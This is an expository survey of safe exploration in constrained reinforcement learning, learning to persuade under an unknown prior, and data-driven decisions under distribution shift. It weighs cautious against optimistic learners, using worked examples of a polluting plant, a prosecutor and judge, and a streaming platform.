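*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies the drawbacks of caution when training on human judgements. Its method starts from a feasible policy and limits the size of each update so that no constraint can lose more than half its remaining slack. The method also has to keep the slightly altered policies it runs to collect feedback feasible. In a small simulated problem with three constraints, it never ran an infeasible policy. An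 established method that tolerates violations ended closer to the best possible reward, but between 67% and 69% of its successive policies were infeasible.

They also fine-tuned a small language model, adjusting only eight parameters and using simulated judges. The cautious method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74 without running an infeasible version. The other method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its versions appeared to break the harmlessness limit. Its feasible versions alone averaged 2.86, so a developer who doesn't mind running infeasible versions during training could discard them afterwards and still get a more helpful model than the cautious method produced.

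## When does accepting early violations pay off?

In the last experiment, the cautious method never ran an infeasible language model, but it ended with a less helpful one. This trade-off is common because a learner that must prove an action safe before using it learns slowly about everything else. A learner can instead be optimistic about constraints as well as rewards, using any action that might still be within the limit and dropping it once the data show that it isn't.

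The plant may release at most 10 kilograms of solvent a day on average. Suppose releases vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 4 kilograms, and the operators always use the most profitable setting that could still be within the limit. After n days on a setting, their optimistic estimate of its average daily release is the observed average minus 1.645 × 4/√n. The table shows how long a setting that breaks the limit typically stays in use.

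| True release (kg a day) | Excess per day (kg) | Days until the data rule it out | Total excess (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 11 | 1 | 44 | 44 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 4,330 | 433 |

Settings far above the limit add little to the total, because a few days are enough to rule them out. The worst case is an excess so small that it takes the whole period to detect. Over 1,000 days, that is about 0.2 kilograms a day, or 208 kilograms in total. Over 100,000 days it is about 0.02 kilograms a day, or 2,080 in total. The largest possible violation therefore grows like √T, and the average per day tends to zero. (Operators who check every day need a slightly wider allowance, which adds a logarithmic factor.)

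If every unsafe action exceeds the limit by at least some fixed margin, total violation should grow much more slowly than √T. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* for SVAE, an algorithm that starts without a known safe policy. SVAE's total violation grows like √T at worst, but only like a power of log T when there is such a margin.

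### Optimism about costs and rewards

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) applies this idea to sequential decisions. Before each episode, its algorithm, OptCMDP, lowers every estimated cost by an error allowance and raises the estimated rewards in the same way. It also considers all transition probabilities that fit the data. A linear program then finds the policy that looks best under the most favourable combination.

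The truly best policy always passes this test, because its optimistic cost is no higher than its true cost, which is within the limit. The chosen policy therefore looks at least as good as the best policy really is. The chosen policy's optimistic cost is also within the limit, so its true cost can exceed the limit by no more than the error in that estimate. Running the policy produces data that shrink this error. Over T episodes, total regret and total violation are both at most of order √T.

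A cautious learner's regret grows as the Slater margin ρ shrinks, but the regret bound for OptCMDP does not. In the previous section's example, ρ was 0.1, and a cautious learner spent about 10,000 of a million episodes on the safest policy in case the best action exceeded the limit by 0.001. An optimistic learner uses the best action in every episode. If that action is over the limit, the violations add up to 1,000, but the optimistic learner earns up to 10,000 more units of reward than the cautious one, which is up to 1/ρ = 10 units of reward per unit of violation.

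No algorithm can get the lower regret without risking the violations. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) construct two problems that are hard to tell apart. If an algorithm's violation grows more slowly than √T in one, its regret is at least of order √T/ρ in the other.

A learner can violate constraints during training without its final policy violating them. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, use optimistic cost estimates while exploring, and tighten the limit slightly if the final policy must be strictly feasible. Relaxed feasibility takes S × A × H³/ε² episodes of H steps for a tolerated loss of ε, ignoring constants and logarithms, and strict feasibility takes H²/ρ² times as many. These figures match the best possible ones for a learner with a simulator that can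 start from any state, so a learner that may break the limit during training doesn't need such a simulator to achieve them.

Efroni and colleagues think that methods that use a baseline to build up a surplus are too conservative to perform well in practice. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022) supports this with simulations of one-step problems in which rewards and costs are weighted sums of features. Optimism about both rewards and costs greatly improved performance over earlier methods that were pessimistic about costs, with a relatively mild increase in violations.

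### Do safe rounds make up for unsafe ones?

The totals so far count only the excess in unsafe rounds. Some guarantees also subtract the slack in safe rounds, which can hide large violations. Suppose the plant alternates between 12 and 8 kilograms for 100 days. It exceeds the 10-kilogram limit by 2 kilograms on 50 days, for a total violation of 100 kilograms, but subtracting the slack on the other 50 days reduces the total to zero. Stradi and colleagues object to this offsetting because avoiding a collision today does not undo yesterday's car crash.

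Learners do alternate like this in practice. Many popular algorithms penalize the constrained quantity, raising the penalty after episodes above the limit and lowering it after episodes below. While the penalty is low, the learner takes risks, which raises the penalty until the learner becomes too cautious, and then the penalty falls again. The policies can keep going above and below the limit even if their average is right. Efroni and colleagues analysed two algorithms of this type, which need less computation than OptCMDP, and could bound their violation only by letting episodes below the limit offset those above it.

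Later work removed this weakness. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds up only the excesses and uses a penalty that grows exponentially with the total. Regret and total violation, with no offsetting, both grow like √T. The learner needs no baseline, and the result holds even if no policy leaves any slack. It also holds if the costs change arbitrarily between episodes, as long as the learner sees the full costs after each one. In that case, regret compares the learner with the best policy that would have complied every time.

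Even these guarantees limit only the expected total cost of an episode, so a safe step can still offset an unsafe one within it.

### A penalty that never falls

Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, rule this out by giving every step its own limit and counting every excess. They assume that each state has a safe action, but which one is unknown. They argue that the learner should quickly try actions that look risky, because what it learns will make most later rounds safer and more rewarding.

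In each state, their algorithm, LSVI-AE, picks the action with the highest value of

optimistic estimate of total reward − Z × (optimistic estimate of the excess cost)

where the excess counts as zero if the estimated cost is within the limit. An action that the learner has hardly tried has a very low optimistic cost, so it carries no penalty. The factor Z starts at 1, rises by the size of each violation, and is at least k after k episodes. After 1,000 episodes, an apparent excess of 0.1 therefore costs at least 100 units of reward. Because Z never falls, a run of safe steps doesn't make later violations any cheaper.

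Regret and violation both grow like √T. Wei and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can keep violation below this order on the hardest problems. This limit does not apply to zero-violation methods, because they start with prior knowledge of what is safe. SVAE's slower growth does not contradict it either, because SVAE's better bound assumes a fixed gap, while the hardest problem changes with the number of episodes.

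LSVI-AE was tested on Frozen Lake, a simulated ten-by-ten grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without hitting hazards. The agent moves in the intended direction 90% of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Over 1,000 episodes of 15 steps, LSVI-AE earned about as much reward as a learner that ignored the hazards, and it hit far fewer of them. A third learner used a penalty that falls after safe steps. It made little progress, and its only advantage over the learner that ignored the hazards was that it hit fewer of them.

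The third learner probably failed because safe steps offset violations. Each hazard raised its penalty by 1 and each safe step lowered it by 1, so the penalty would stay near zero even if the agent hit a hazard half the time. The experiment is good evidence for a penalty that doesn't fall, but it provides little evidence about optimism versus caution, because none of the three learners was cautious. The theoretical bound is of little help here either. Without constants and logarithms, it is about 9,500 units of violation, while an agent that hit a hazard at every step would reach 15,000.

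### Can the total violation stay constant?

A learner can also start with a large safety margin and shrink it as the estimates improve. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, do this in an algorithm called FlexDOME. In episode t, the excess over the limit is at most

learning error in episode t − safety margin in episode t

or zero if this is negative. If the margin shrinks no faster than the error and starts large enough, the difference is eventually negative, so only the early episodes add to the total. Apart from logarithmic factors, the violation then stays constant however long the learner runs.

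Keeping a margin lowers reward in every episode, roughly in proportion to the margin's size. FlexDOME's margin shrinks like t^(−1/6), so after a million episodes it is still about a tenth of its original size. The total loss grows like T^(5/6), which is 100,000 for a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √T. Shrinking the margin faster wouldn't help, because the proven bound on FlexDOME's learning error also shrinks only like t^(−1/6). The rate is slow partly because of extra terms that stop the policies from swinging around the limit and using up the margin.

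A constant violation can still be large. The proof allows the maximum violation in every early episode, and the number of such episodes grows at least like H⁹. For episodes of five steps, this factor alone is about two million. In practice, FlexDOME did much better. On random problems with 20 states and five steps, averaged over five runs, it kept violations near zero, while two other methods oscillated and kept accumulating violations. FlexDOME had slightly more regret than the better of the two. However, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 to make the method less conservative, so the theorem doesn't cover the version they tested.

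CV-OPS, an algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, violates constraints only while it searches for a baseline. The search ignores reward and uses two learners. One chooses policies that reduce costs, and the other puts more weight on whichever constraint those policies violate most. The search ends when the total measured slack clearly exceeds the possible error. Over t episodes, the slack grows roughly like ρt and the error like √t, so the search should take about 1/ρ² episodes. The proven bound is of order 1/ρ⁴ because the error also contains a logarithmic factor.

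CV-OPS picks its baseline at random from the policies in the search. With high probability, this baseline has an expected slack of at least ρ/2. The algorithm then switches to S-OPS, the cautious mixing method from the previous section. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* had left open whether a learner could use optimism to gather information quickly and then stay cautious to limit the damage, and CV-OPS comes close to answering that question.

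The table compares the bounds for small margins, leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on problem size. The bounds for CV-OPS and MA-OPS come from Zuo and Stradi. MA-OPS is the zero-violation method that starts from a baseline with margin d.

| Algorithm | Needs a baseline | Order of the regret bound | Order of the violation bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | No | √T | √T |
| FlexDOME | No | T^(5/6) | Constant |
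| CV-OPS | No | √T/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴ | 1/ρ⁴ |
| MA-OPS | Yes | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) | 0 |

Whether CV-OPS has a better violation bound than OptCMDP depends on ρ and the number of episodes, T. If ρ is 0.5, then 1/ρ⁴ is 16, and √T exceeds that after 256 episodes. If ρ is 0.1, then 1/ρ⁴ is 10,000, and √T exceeds that only after 100 million episodes.

### When to accept violations and when to avoid them

Suppose the plant has a baseline that releases 8 kilograms a day and ten untried settings. Nine release 14 kilograms a day, the most any setting can. The tenth is clean and earns $100 a day more than everything else. Optimistic operators need three days to rule out each bad setting. If they try the clean one last, they will have spent 27 days at 14 kilograms and released 108 kilograms over the limit.

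Cautious operators mix in two baseline days for every trial day, so they find the good setting 54 days later and lose $5,400, or $50 for each kilogram of excess avoided. If the baseline releases 9.9 kilograms, they need 40 baseline days for every trial day and lose $108,000, or $1,000 per kilogram. In general, the cost of avoiding a unit of excess is the daily gain from the better setting divided by the baseline's margin below the limit. Early violations pay off most when the baseline is close to the limit and a better action would earn much more.

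But mixing doesn't prevent any of the 27 bad days. If a single day at 14 kilograms kills the fish, the operators need a method that certifies each setting before they use it, or they have to stay with the baseline.

Optimism about constraints is easier to justify when the harm from violating them can be pooled or reversed. A company that exceeds its electricity allowance on Monday can make up for it by Friday, so the measure of violation should let later savings offset earlier overuse. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) studies learners that have to estimate the limit itself, and suggests an optimistic estimate when some risk is acceptable in exchange for faster learning, as in loosely constrained resource allocation.

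Early violations are harder to justify when the harm is irreversible. Zuo and colleagues mention automated anaesthesia, where even a few severe violations may do permanent damage. In their other example, a power grid, each overload adds to the wear on the equipment. The operator could accept a small total overload, but shouldn't offset it with days when the load stayed under the limit.

Accepting early violations also calls for caution when the people harmed are not the ones who benefit later. If a clinic learns a dosing rule by trial, the first patients suffer the overdoses that make dosing safer for later patients. The clinic might find the total harm acceptable, but the patients who were overdosed could reasonably disagree.

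Optimism also pays off only when feedback is prompt and there is enough time to use it. The plant's operators drop a bad setting after three days only because they measure its releases. If the harm took 20 years to appear, their optimistic estimate would stay low and they would keep using the setting. If the plant were going to close after 30 days, a search of 27 days would bring in only $300.

### A catastrophe in the first round

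The most serious objection to all these guarantees is that they limit only the total violation. A plant could release 1,000 kilograms too much on its first day, comply every day after that, and still have a constant total violation. Not letting safe days offset unsafe ones doesn't solve this, because one day with an excess of 1,000 kilograms still adds up to the same total as 1,000 days with an excess of 1 kilogram.

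The proofs assume costs within a fixed range, usually 0 to 1 per step. This limits the damage any single step can do, but the size of that limit depends on what a cost of 1 represents. If it represents a poisoned river, a total violation of 1,000 could mean 1,000 poisoned rivers, while an ordinary excess might measure only 0.0001. With error allowances based on the full range of costs, the learner would need around 100 million observations to detect an excess that small.

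A learner without a safe starting point can't be sure of complying even in the first round, so if it has to start learning, it has no better option than to accept early violations. But Stradi and colleagues note that in many applications a "do-nothing" policy breaks no constraint. Someone who has such a policy can use it as a baseline, or decide that learning by trial is too risky.

Wei and colleagues argue that early risks make later rounds safer, but this holds only if there are later rounds. A catastrophe may end the operation, or leave the learner in a state from which every path is unsafe. SVAE treats an action as unsafe if it can lead to such a trap, but it can't identify the traps at the start.

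The best answer is probably to treat catastrophes separately. Suppose the plant installs a valve that closes automatically once the day's release reaches 20 kilograms. No day can then exceed the limit by more than 10 kilograms, whatever the operators believe about a setting, so they can be optimistic about releases below 20 kilograms. This works only if the valve doesn't rely on the same estimates as the operators.

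## What if the constraint depends on what other people choose to do?

When the plant exceeds its limit by a kilogram, it does roughly a kilogram's worth of harm. A small violation can do much more harm when the constraint depends on whether another person agrees. For example, a seller who asks slightly more than a buyer will pay loses the whole sale.

Economists study this problem in the theory of persuasion. In the standard model, from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a *sender* decides in advance how to report on the state of the world. A *receiver* hears the report and chooses an action that affects them both. The sender can't lie about the result, pay the receiver or give orders, so a report is useful only if the receiver has reason to act on it.

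### A prosecutor and a judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow use the example of a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must by law report the results in full. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants.

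The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. It then points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of these defendants are guilty, so the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting them. Under the model's assumption that she does what the prosecutor wants when she is indifferent, she convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that 70% are innocent. No investigation can produce more convictions, because her belief in guilt has to average 30% over all cases, and a belief of 50% in 60% of cases already brings the average to 30%.

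A sender loses nothing by simply recommending an action, provided the receiver does at least as well by following the recommendation as by doing anything else. A scheme with this property is *persuasive*. In symbols, for every recommended action a and every alternative a′:

Σ μ(ω) × π(a | ω) × [u(a, ω) − u(a′, ω)] ≥ 0, summed over the states ω

Here π(a | ω) is the probability that the sender recommends a in state ω, and u is the receiver's utility. The *prior* μ is the true distribution of states, which in the standard model both sides know before the report. If the sender knows μ and u, it can find the best persuasive scheme by solving a linear program.

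The constraint is active at the prosecutor's best scheme, because if the judge strictly preferred to convict, the prosecutor could let the investigation point to a few more innocent defendants and win more convictions. A prosecutor who has to estimate the prior therefore faces the boundary effect.

### A small violation can cost everything

Suppose only 28% of defendants are guilty and the judge knows it, but the prosecutor still designs the investigation for 30%. The investigation points to guilt in 58.9% of cases, but only 47.6% of those defendants are guilty. The judge does better by acquitting everyone than by following the investigation's findings, so she acquits everyone. The prosecutor wins no cases, but would have won 28% of them by revealing the truth.

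A prosecutor who instead designs the investigation for a 27% guilt rate lets it point to 37% of the innocent defendants. The judge is then 51.3% sure of guilt and convicts in 54.6% of cases, close to the attainable 56%.

| Share of guilty defendants the prosecutor designs for | Convictions when the true share is 28% |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0% |
| 28% | 56% |
| 27% | 54.6% |
| 25% | 52% |
| 20% | 46% |
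| 0% (reveal the truth) | 28% |

If the prosecutor designs for a share p below the true share μ, the conviction rate falls by (μ − p)/(1 − p), which is small when p is close to μ. If p is even slightly above μ, the conviction rate falls to zero.

More data doesn't solve this problem for a plug-in decision. If the prosecutor estimates the share from past cases, the estimate is too high about half the time, however many cases there are. The average conviction rate therefore approaches 28%, half of 56%, which is no better than the prosecutor would get by revealing the truth. For the plant, more data makes the excess negligible.

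The best safety margin also changes with the amount of data. Suppose the prosecutor must fix the scheme once and wants the highest average conviction rate. With 1,000 past cases, the best margin is about 2.2 standard errors, and the average conviction rate is about 51%. With 100,000 cases, the best margin is about 3.1 standard errors. With more data, each standard error of margin lowers the conviction rate by less, while a refusal lowers it by as much as before, so the prosecutor should use more standard errors of margin to make a refusal less likely.

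The margin also benefits the judge. She would be right in 72% of cases if she acquitted everyone, and a scheme designed for exactly 28% leaves her no better off. The scheme designed for 27% raises her accuracy to 73.4%.

A prosecutor may know much less than this. In an example from *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the judge knows the prior, but the prosecutor knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If the judge is barely convinced in every conviction and certain of innocence in every acquittal, 20% of defendants are guilty. If she is certain of guilt in every conviction and barely unconvinced in every acquittal, 70% are guilty. To be safe, the prosecutor would have to assume that only 20% are guilty.

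### Schemes that work for every plausible prior

A sender who faces a long series of receivers can learn the prior along the way. Zu, Iyer and Xu (2021), in *Learning to Persuade on the Fly*, consider a platform that recommends content from a new channel. The platform sees the quality of each item before recommending it, but neither the platform nor its users know how often the channel produces good items. In each round, their algorithm does the following:

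1. It calculates how often each state has occurred so far.
2. It forms a confidence set of priors close to these frequencies.
3. Among the schemes that are persuasive for every prior in the set, it picks the one that is best for the sender under the observed frequencies.

Such a scheme always exists, because recommending whatever is best for the receiver in the actual state is persuasive under any prior. The sender therefore starts with a baseline policy that doesn't require knowing the prior.

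With high probability, the algorithm is persuasive in all T rounds, and its regret is of order √(T log T). The proof shows that the loss from being persuasive for a whole set of priors grows at most in proportion to the size of the set, as in the prosecutor's case. The proof requires that every state has some minimum probability and that every action is best for the receiver over a reasonably wide range of beliefs. If an action is best only over a very narrow range, a safe scheme may have to stop recommending it.

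The algorithm is very cautious in practice. Suppose it runs for 10,000 cases with the settings Zu and colleagues use to guarantee persuasion in every round with 99% probability. For roughly the first 1,300 cases, the margin is larger than the estimated share of guilty defendants, so the prosecutor has to reveal everything. After all 10,000, the margin is still about ten percentage points. If the estimate is 28%, the prosecutor must act as if only about 18% of defendants were guilty, and wins 43% of cases. A normal approximation that divides the 1% risk evenly among the rounds would need a margin of only about two points.

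No algorithm can do much better than √T in this setting. Zu and colleagues construct a problem in which the sender wants either of two actions, each of which the receiver takes only in a narrow range of beliefs. Two priors that differ by about 1/√T are hard to tell apart in T rounds, and a scheme that is persuasive under both loses on the order of 1/√T in every round. Even if occasional failures are allowed, either the expected number of unpersuasive rounds or the regret in the other rounds is at least of order √T.

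Users who don't know the prior may follow a recommendation that isn't persuasive, so a violation doesn't necessarily harm the platform that day. Zu and colleagues justify the constraint as a way to protect the platform's reputation, since users may later discover how good the recommended items were.

### Learning from refusals

If receivers do know the prior, their refusals reveal something about it, which *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (Li and Lin, 2024) uses to learn much faster. The judge convicts on a report of guilt only if the true share of guilty defendants is at least as high as the share the prosecutor designed for. The prosecutor can start with a range of 0 to 50%, design for 25%, and see what the judge does. If she convicts, the true share is between 25% and 50%, and the prosecutor tries 37.5% next.

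Ten informative decisions by the judge narrow the range to 0.05 percentage points. A decision is informative only when the investigation points to guilt, so getting ten takes about 18 cases on average when the true share is 28%. The prosecutor would need about 800,000 cases to get a standard error that small by counting guilty defendants.

After this search, Li and Lin add a safety margin, because even a scheme designed for a prior very close to the true one can leave the sender with an arbitrarily low payoff. They adjust the scheme so that the recommended action is more clearly the best one under the receiver's updated belief. Total regret is of order log T, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this order in general. The √T result of Zu and colleagues is consistent with this, because their receivers know no more than the sender and so their choices reveal nothing about the prior.

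The sender can reduce the number of refusals further by approaching the limit from the safe side. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, study receivers who give new evidence too little weight. After a report that should lead to a belief ν, such a receiver holds the belief

α × ν + (1 − α) × prior

where α is between 0 and 1 and the sender doesn't know it. With a prior of 30% and an α of 0.8, the standard scheme takes the judge only to 46%, so she acquits. The prosecutor has to make the evidence strong enough for a belief of 55%, which limits convictions to 54.5%. If α is below about 0.29, even proof of guilt won't persuade her.

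A sender who assumes too low an α makes the evidence stronger than necessary and loses a little, but one who assumes too high an α may lose everything. The algorithm of Pan and colleagues therefore starts with a low value and raises it in equal steps until the receiver refuses. The true value must lie between the last two values tried, so the algorithm returns to the lower one and repeats the search with a step equal to the square of the previous step.

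Successive rounds of the search use steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. After the search narrows α to a range of length L, the next round takes up to 1/L steps, and each successful step loses an amount proportional to L. Each round therefore loses a roughly constant amount in total and ends with at most one refusal. For a million interactions, six rounds are enough, whereas repeated halving takes 20 tests, any of which could end in a refusal. The regret is of order log log T. Li and Lin obtain the same order for an unknown prior when the receiver has two actions and the sender always prefers the same one.

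These fast methods depend on receivers who respond consistently. If the judge refuses once by mistake, the prosecutor looks for the limit in the wrong range from then on. Pan and colleagues leave noisy responses as an open problem. Both papers also assume that receivers care only about the current decision. A judge who faces the same prosecutor every week could refuse on purpose to get more informative investigations.

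Receivers may also have information of their own. Suppose the judge has a private source that is right 60% of the time. After a report designed to leave her 50% sure of guilt, she convicts only if her source also indicates guilt. That happens half the time, so the conviction rate drops from 60% to 30%. A prosecutor who knew about the source could make the reports strong enough to convince her even when it indicated innocence, and win 50% of cases. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies a sender who doesn't know how the receiver's source works. Its algorithm explores and then commits to a scheme, with an expected regret of order T^(3/4).

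### When the sender doesn't know what receivers want

A streaming platform often doesn't know how much users will enjoy a film. *Markov Persuasion Processes* (Bacchiocchi, Stradi and colleagues, 2024) studies a sender who knows neither the prior nor the receivers' rewards. A new receiver acts at each step, and each action affects the situation the next receiver faces. The *violation* is the total amount that receivers lose, on average, by following recommendations instead of choosing the best alternative.

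Such a sender can't both be sure of being persuasive in every round and keep regret growing more slowly than T. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove this with only two actions and no hidden information. Suppose the platform earns 1 when a viewer watches film A and nothing when the viewer watches film B. Viewers may like B slightly less than A or slightly more. The platform sees only how much they enjoy the film they watch, and they enjoy A equally in both cases, so it can tell the cases apart only by recommending B.

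Detecting a difference of size g takes about 1/g² recommendations of B. If the platform recommends B in only about T^α rounds, it can miss any difference smaller than about T^(−α/2). If viewers prefer B by that much, they lose about T × T^(−α/2) in total when the platform recommends A in the remaining rounds. A regret of order T^α therefore comes with a violation of order T^(1−α/2), for any α between 1/2 and 1. The table applies these formulas to a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

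| α | Order of regret | Order of violation | Undetected loss per round | Regret, T = 1,000,000 | Violation, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | √T | T^(3/4) | 0.03 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| 2/3 | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | T | √T | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The regret bound is useless when α = 1, because the platform can't lose more than 1 per round anyway. With α = 1/2, the platform loses little, and most of the harm from what it doesn't know falls on viewers.

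Bacchiocchi and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves every combination in this range. It first spends about T^α episodes on each combination of state, outcome and action, using policies chosen to observe that combination as often as possible. During this exploration, it uses only policies that might be persuasive given the data so far, which limits the violation. For the remaining episodes, it uses optimistic estimates of both the sender's reward and the constraints.

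This result differs from that of Zu and colleagues because their sender knows the receivers' rewards. Such a sender can always recommend what is best for the receiver in the current state, even without knowing the prior. Without knowledge of the rewards, the sender can't fall back on such recommendations, and in the example with two films, even knowing the prior perfectly wouldn't help. An earlier algorithm for the same kind of sequential problem supports this explanation. Its sender knows the receivers' rewards but not the prior or the transition probabilities, and Bacchiocchi and colleagues report that it is persuasive in every episode with high probability, with regret that grows like √T.

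Not knowing the rewards matters much less when feedback is better. If the platform could also see how much viewers would have enjoyed the films they didn't watch, it could recommend A and learn about B at the same time. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that regret and violation can then both be of order √T, or about 1,000 each in the example.

The problem also changes when receivers know their own interests. In *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024), the sender again knows neither the prior nor the receiver's utility, but the receiver knows both and always chooses its best action. A bad scheme then harms only the sender, who can learn from the receiver's choices. Regret grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and there is no separate constraint violation to trade off against it.

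The regret bound, however, grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. With ten of each, it contains a factor of 184,756. Some exponential growth is unavoidable, because the action the sender wants may be the receiver's best choice at only one belief, and the sender may have to search through a huge number of candidates to find that belief. Even an arbitrarily small error can make the sender miss it, so the algorithm has to learn the boundaries between the receiver's choices exactly.

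### Will receivers keep following?

Bacchiocchi and colleagues assume that receivers don't know their own rewards and always do what the sender recommends. The justification is that the average violation per round tends to zero, so following the recommendations is in the receivers' interest. The assumption is reasonable for viewers who can't tell the difference between two almost equally good films. It is less reasonable for the first viewers, who get the worst recommendations, and it fails for a receiver like the judge, who knows the odds and refuses as soon as following makes her slightly worse off.

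For receivers like the judge, the number of violations matters more than their total size. A violation of 0.01 in each of a million rounds adds up to 10,000, as in the middle row of the table, but the judge would refuse every time. *Meta-Learning for Repeated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026) applies the same measures of regret and violation to senders who face many related tasks, and describes violations as occurring only in a vanishing fraction of rounds. A total that grows more slowly than T doesn't guarantee this, because the violations could become smaller without becoming rarer. A sender whose receivers can refuse therefore needs either a guarantee that covers every round, like that of Zu and colleagues, or a limit on the number of refusals.

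## What if deployment differs from the data?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the data are a fair sample from the true distribution, so the only problem is having too small a sample. Often, though, the decision-maker has fitted a family of models that doesn't contain the truth (*misspecification*), or the world has changed since the data were gathered (*distribution shift*). Collecting more data reduces sampling error but doesn't by itself help with either problem.

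Suppose the plant's operators measure their units and add the usual 95% margin. A supplier then changes a raw material, and average emissions rise from 1 to 1.2 kilograms per unit.

| Units measured before the change | Typical output | Infeasible plans if the mean stays at 1 | Infeasible plans if the mean rises to 1.2 | Typical emissions after the rise (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 85.9 | 5% | 64% | 103 |
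| 100 | 92.4 | 5% | 99% | 111 |
| 2,500 | 98.4 | 5% | Practically 100% | 118 |

More data makes the result worse here because the margin shrinks while the shift stays the same size. With 2,500 measurements, the plan would comply only if the operators had overestimated the old mean by more than 18 standard errors.

Misspecification can do as much damage. Under the chance constraint that allows the plant to exceed its limit in one month out of twenty, it could make 92 units if their emissions were independent. Suppose instead that units made in the same month share a batch of material, which gives their emissions a pairwise correlation of 0.1. At 92 units, the monthly total then has a standard deviation of 15 kilograms instead of 5, and the risk of exceeding the limit is 30%. To keep that risk at 5%, the plant could make only 78 units. Measuring thousands more single units wouldn't reveal the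 problem, because the operators already have the right mean and standard deviation for a single unit.

They could find the problem by looking at past monthly totals, which reflect the correlation even if nobody has thought of it, but there are far fewer months than units. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) studies this choice between fitted models and plain sample averages. When the model is badly wrong relative to the noise in the data, sample averages lead to the best decisions, a model fitted to produce good decisions comes second, and a model fitted in the ordinary way does worst. The ordinary fit can do better when the model is nearly right, as Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) show in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*.

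Sometimes the model's error has a known limit, which the decision-maker can add to the margin. The rover algorithm of Murali and colleagues estimates a quantity at each location by averaging measurements taken within a radius λ. If the quantity changes by at most L per metre, this average can be off by up to L × λ no matter how many measurements there are, so the algorithm always includes that amount in its error range.

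Faulty records act much like a shift. If 1% of the plant's readings could be completely wrong, and a unit can emit up to 2.5 kilograms, the true mean could be 0.025 higher than the recorded mean, which is more than the margin of 0.016 for 2,500 measurements. Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, warn that protection against one kind of error may not protect against another. A confidence set based on relative entropy handles sampling error efficiently, but it can badly underestimate costs if every reading is slightly off, because relative entropy compares how often each exact value occurs and ignores how close two values are.

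### Why the guarantees lapse

A confidence set protects the decision-maker only if it contains the distribution that determines the cost. After a shift, the set probably still contains the old distribution, but the new one determines the cost.

If conditions change in deployment, the guarantees of the scenario approach and conformal margins no longer hold, because a new case may be much more likely to be extreme than the earlier ones were.

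Part of the guarantee still holds if the shift is small. If the shift moves at most a fraction η of the probability, the risk of a bad outcome rises by at most η, so a plan with a 5% risk has at most an 8% risk after a shift of 3%. To use this bound, the decision-maker needs an upper limit on the size of the shift.

The guarantees also require independent data, which the operators may not have even if the distribution stays the same in deployment. Suppose the 2,500 units came from 25 batches, and all units in a batch emit the same amount. The operators then have only 25 independent measurements. If they calculate the margin as if they had 2,500, their plan is infeasible 43% of the time instead of 5%.

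### Widening the set

A decision-maker who expects a shift can enlarge the confidence set to include distributions some distance from the data. For the plant, allowing for a shift of Wasserstein distance r adds r to the worst-case mean. The table uses 2,500 measurements and an estimate of exactly 1, with emissions in kilograms.

| Allowance for shift (r) | Output | Emissions if the mean stays at 1 | Emissions at 1.1 | Emissions at 1.2 | Emissions at 1.3 |
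|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.4 | 98 | 108 | 118 | 128 |
| 0.1 | 89.6 | 90 | 99 | 107 | 116 |
| 0.2 | 82.2 | 82 | 90 | 99 | 107 |
| 0.3 | 76.0 | 76 | 84 | 91 | 99 |

If the shift is no larger than r, the plan is feasible with at least 95% confidence. Unlike a margin for sampling error, this allowance doesn't shrink as data accumulate. Even with unlimited data, a plant that allows for a shift of 0.2 can make only 83 units a month, 17 fewer than it could have made if no shift ever happens.

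Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out that most existing guarantees for such sets need a radius that shrinks to zero as the sample grows. These guarantees deal with overfitting, not with shift. Li and colleagues instead bound the extra loss under the new distribution by the sum of three terms:

L × (distance from the set to the new distribution) + (a penalty that grows with r) + (terms that don't depend on r)

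Here L limits how fast the loss can change with the outcome. For a decision based on plain sample averages, the distance in the first term is the full distance between the old and new distributions. A larger set reduces that distance but raises the penalty, so the best radius depends on the size of the shift. The bound concerns average loss, so it doesn't guarantee that a separate constraint holds.

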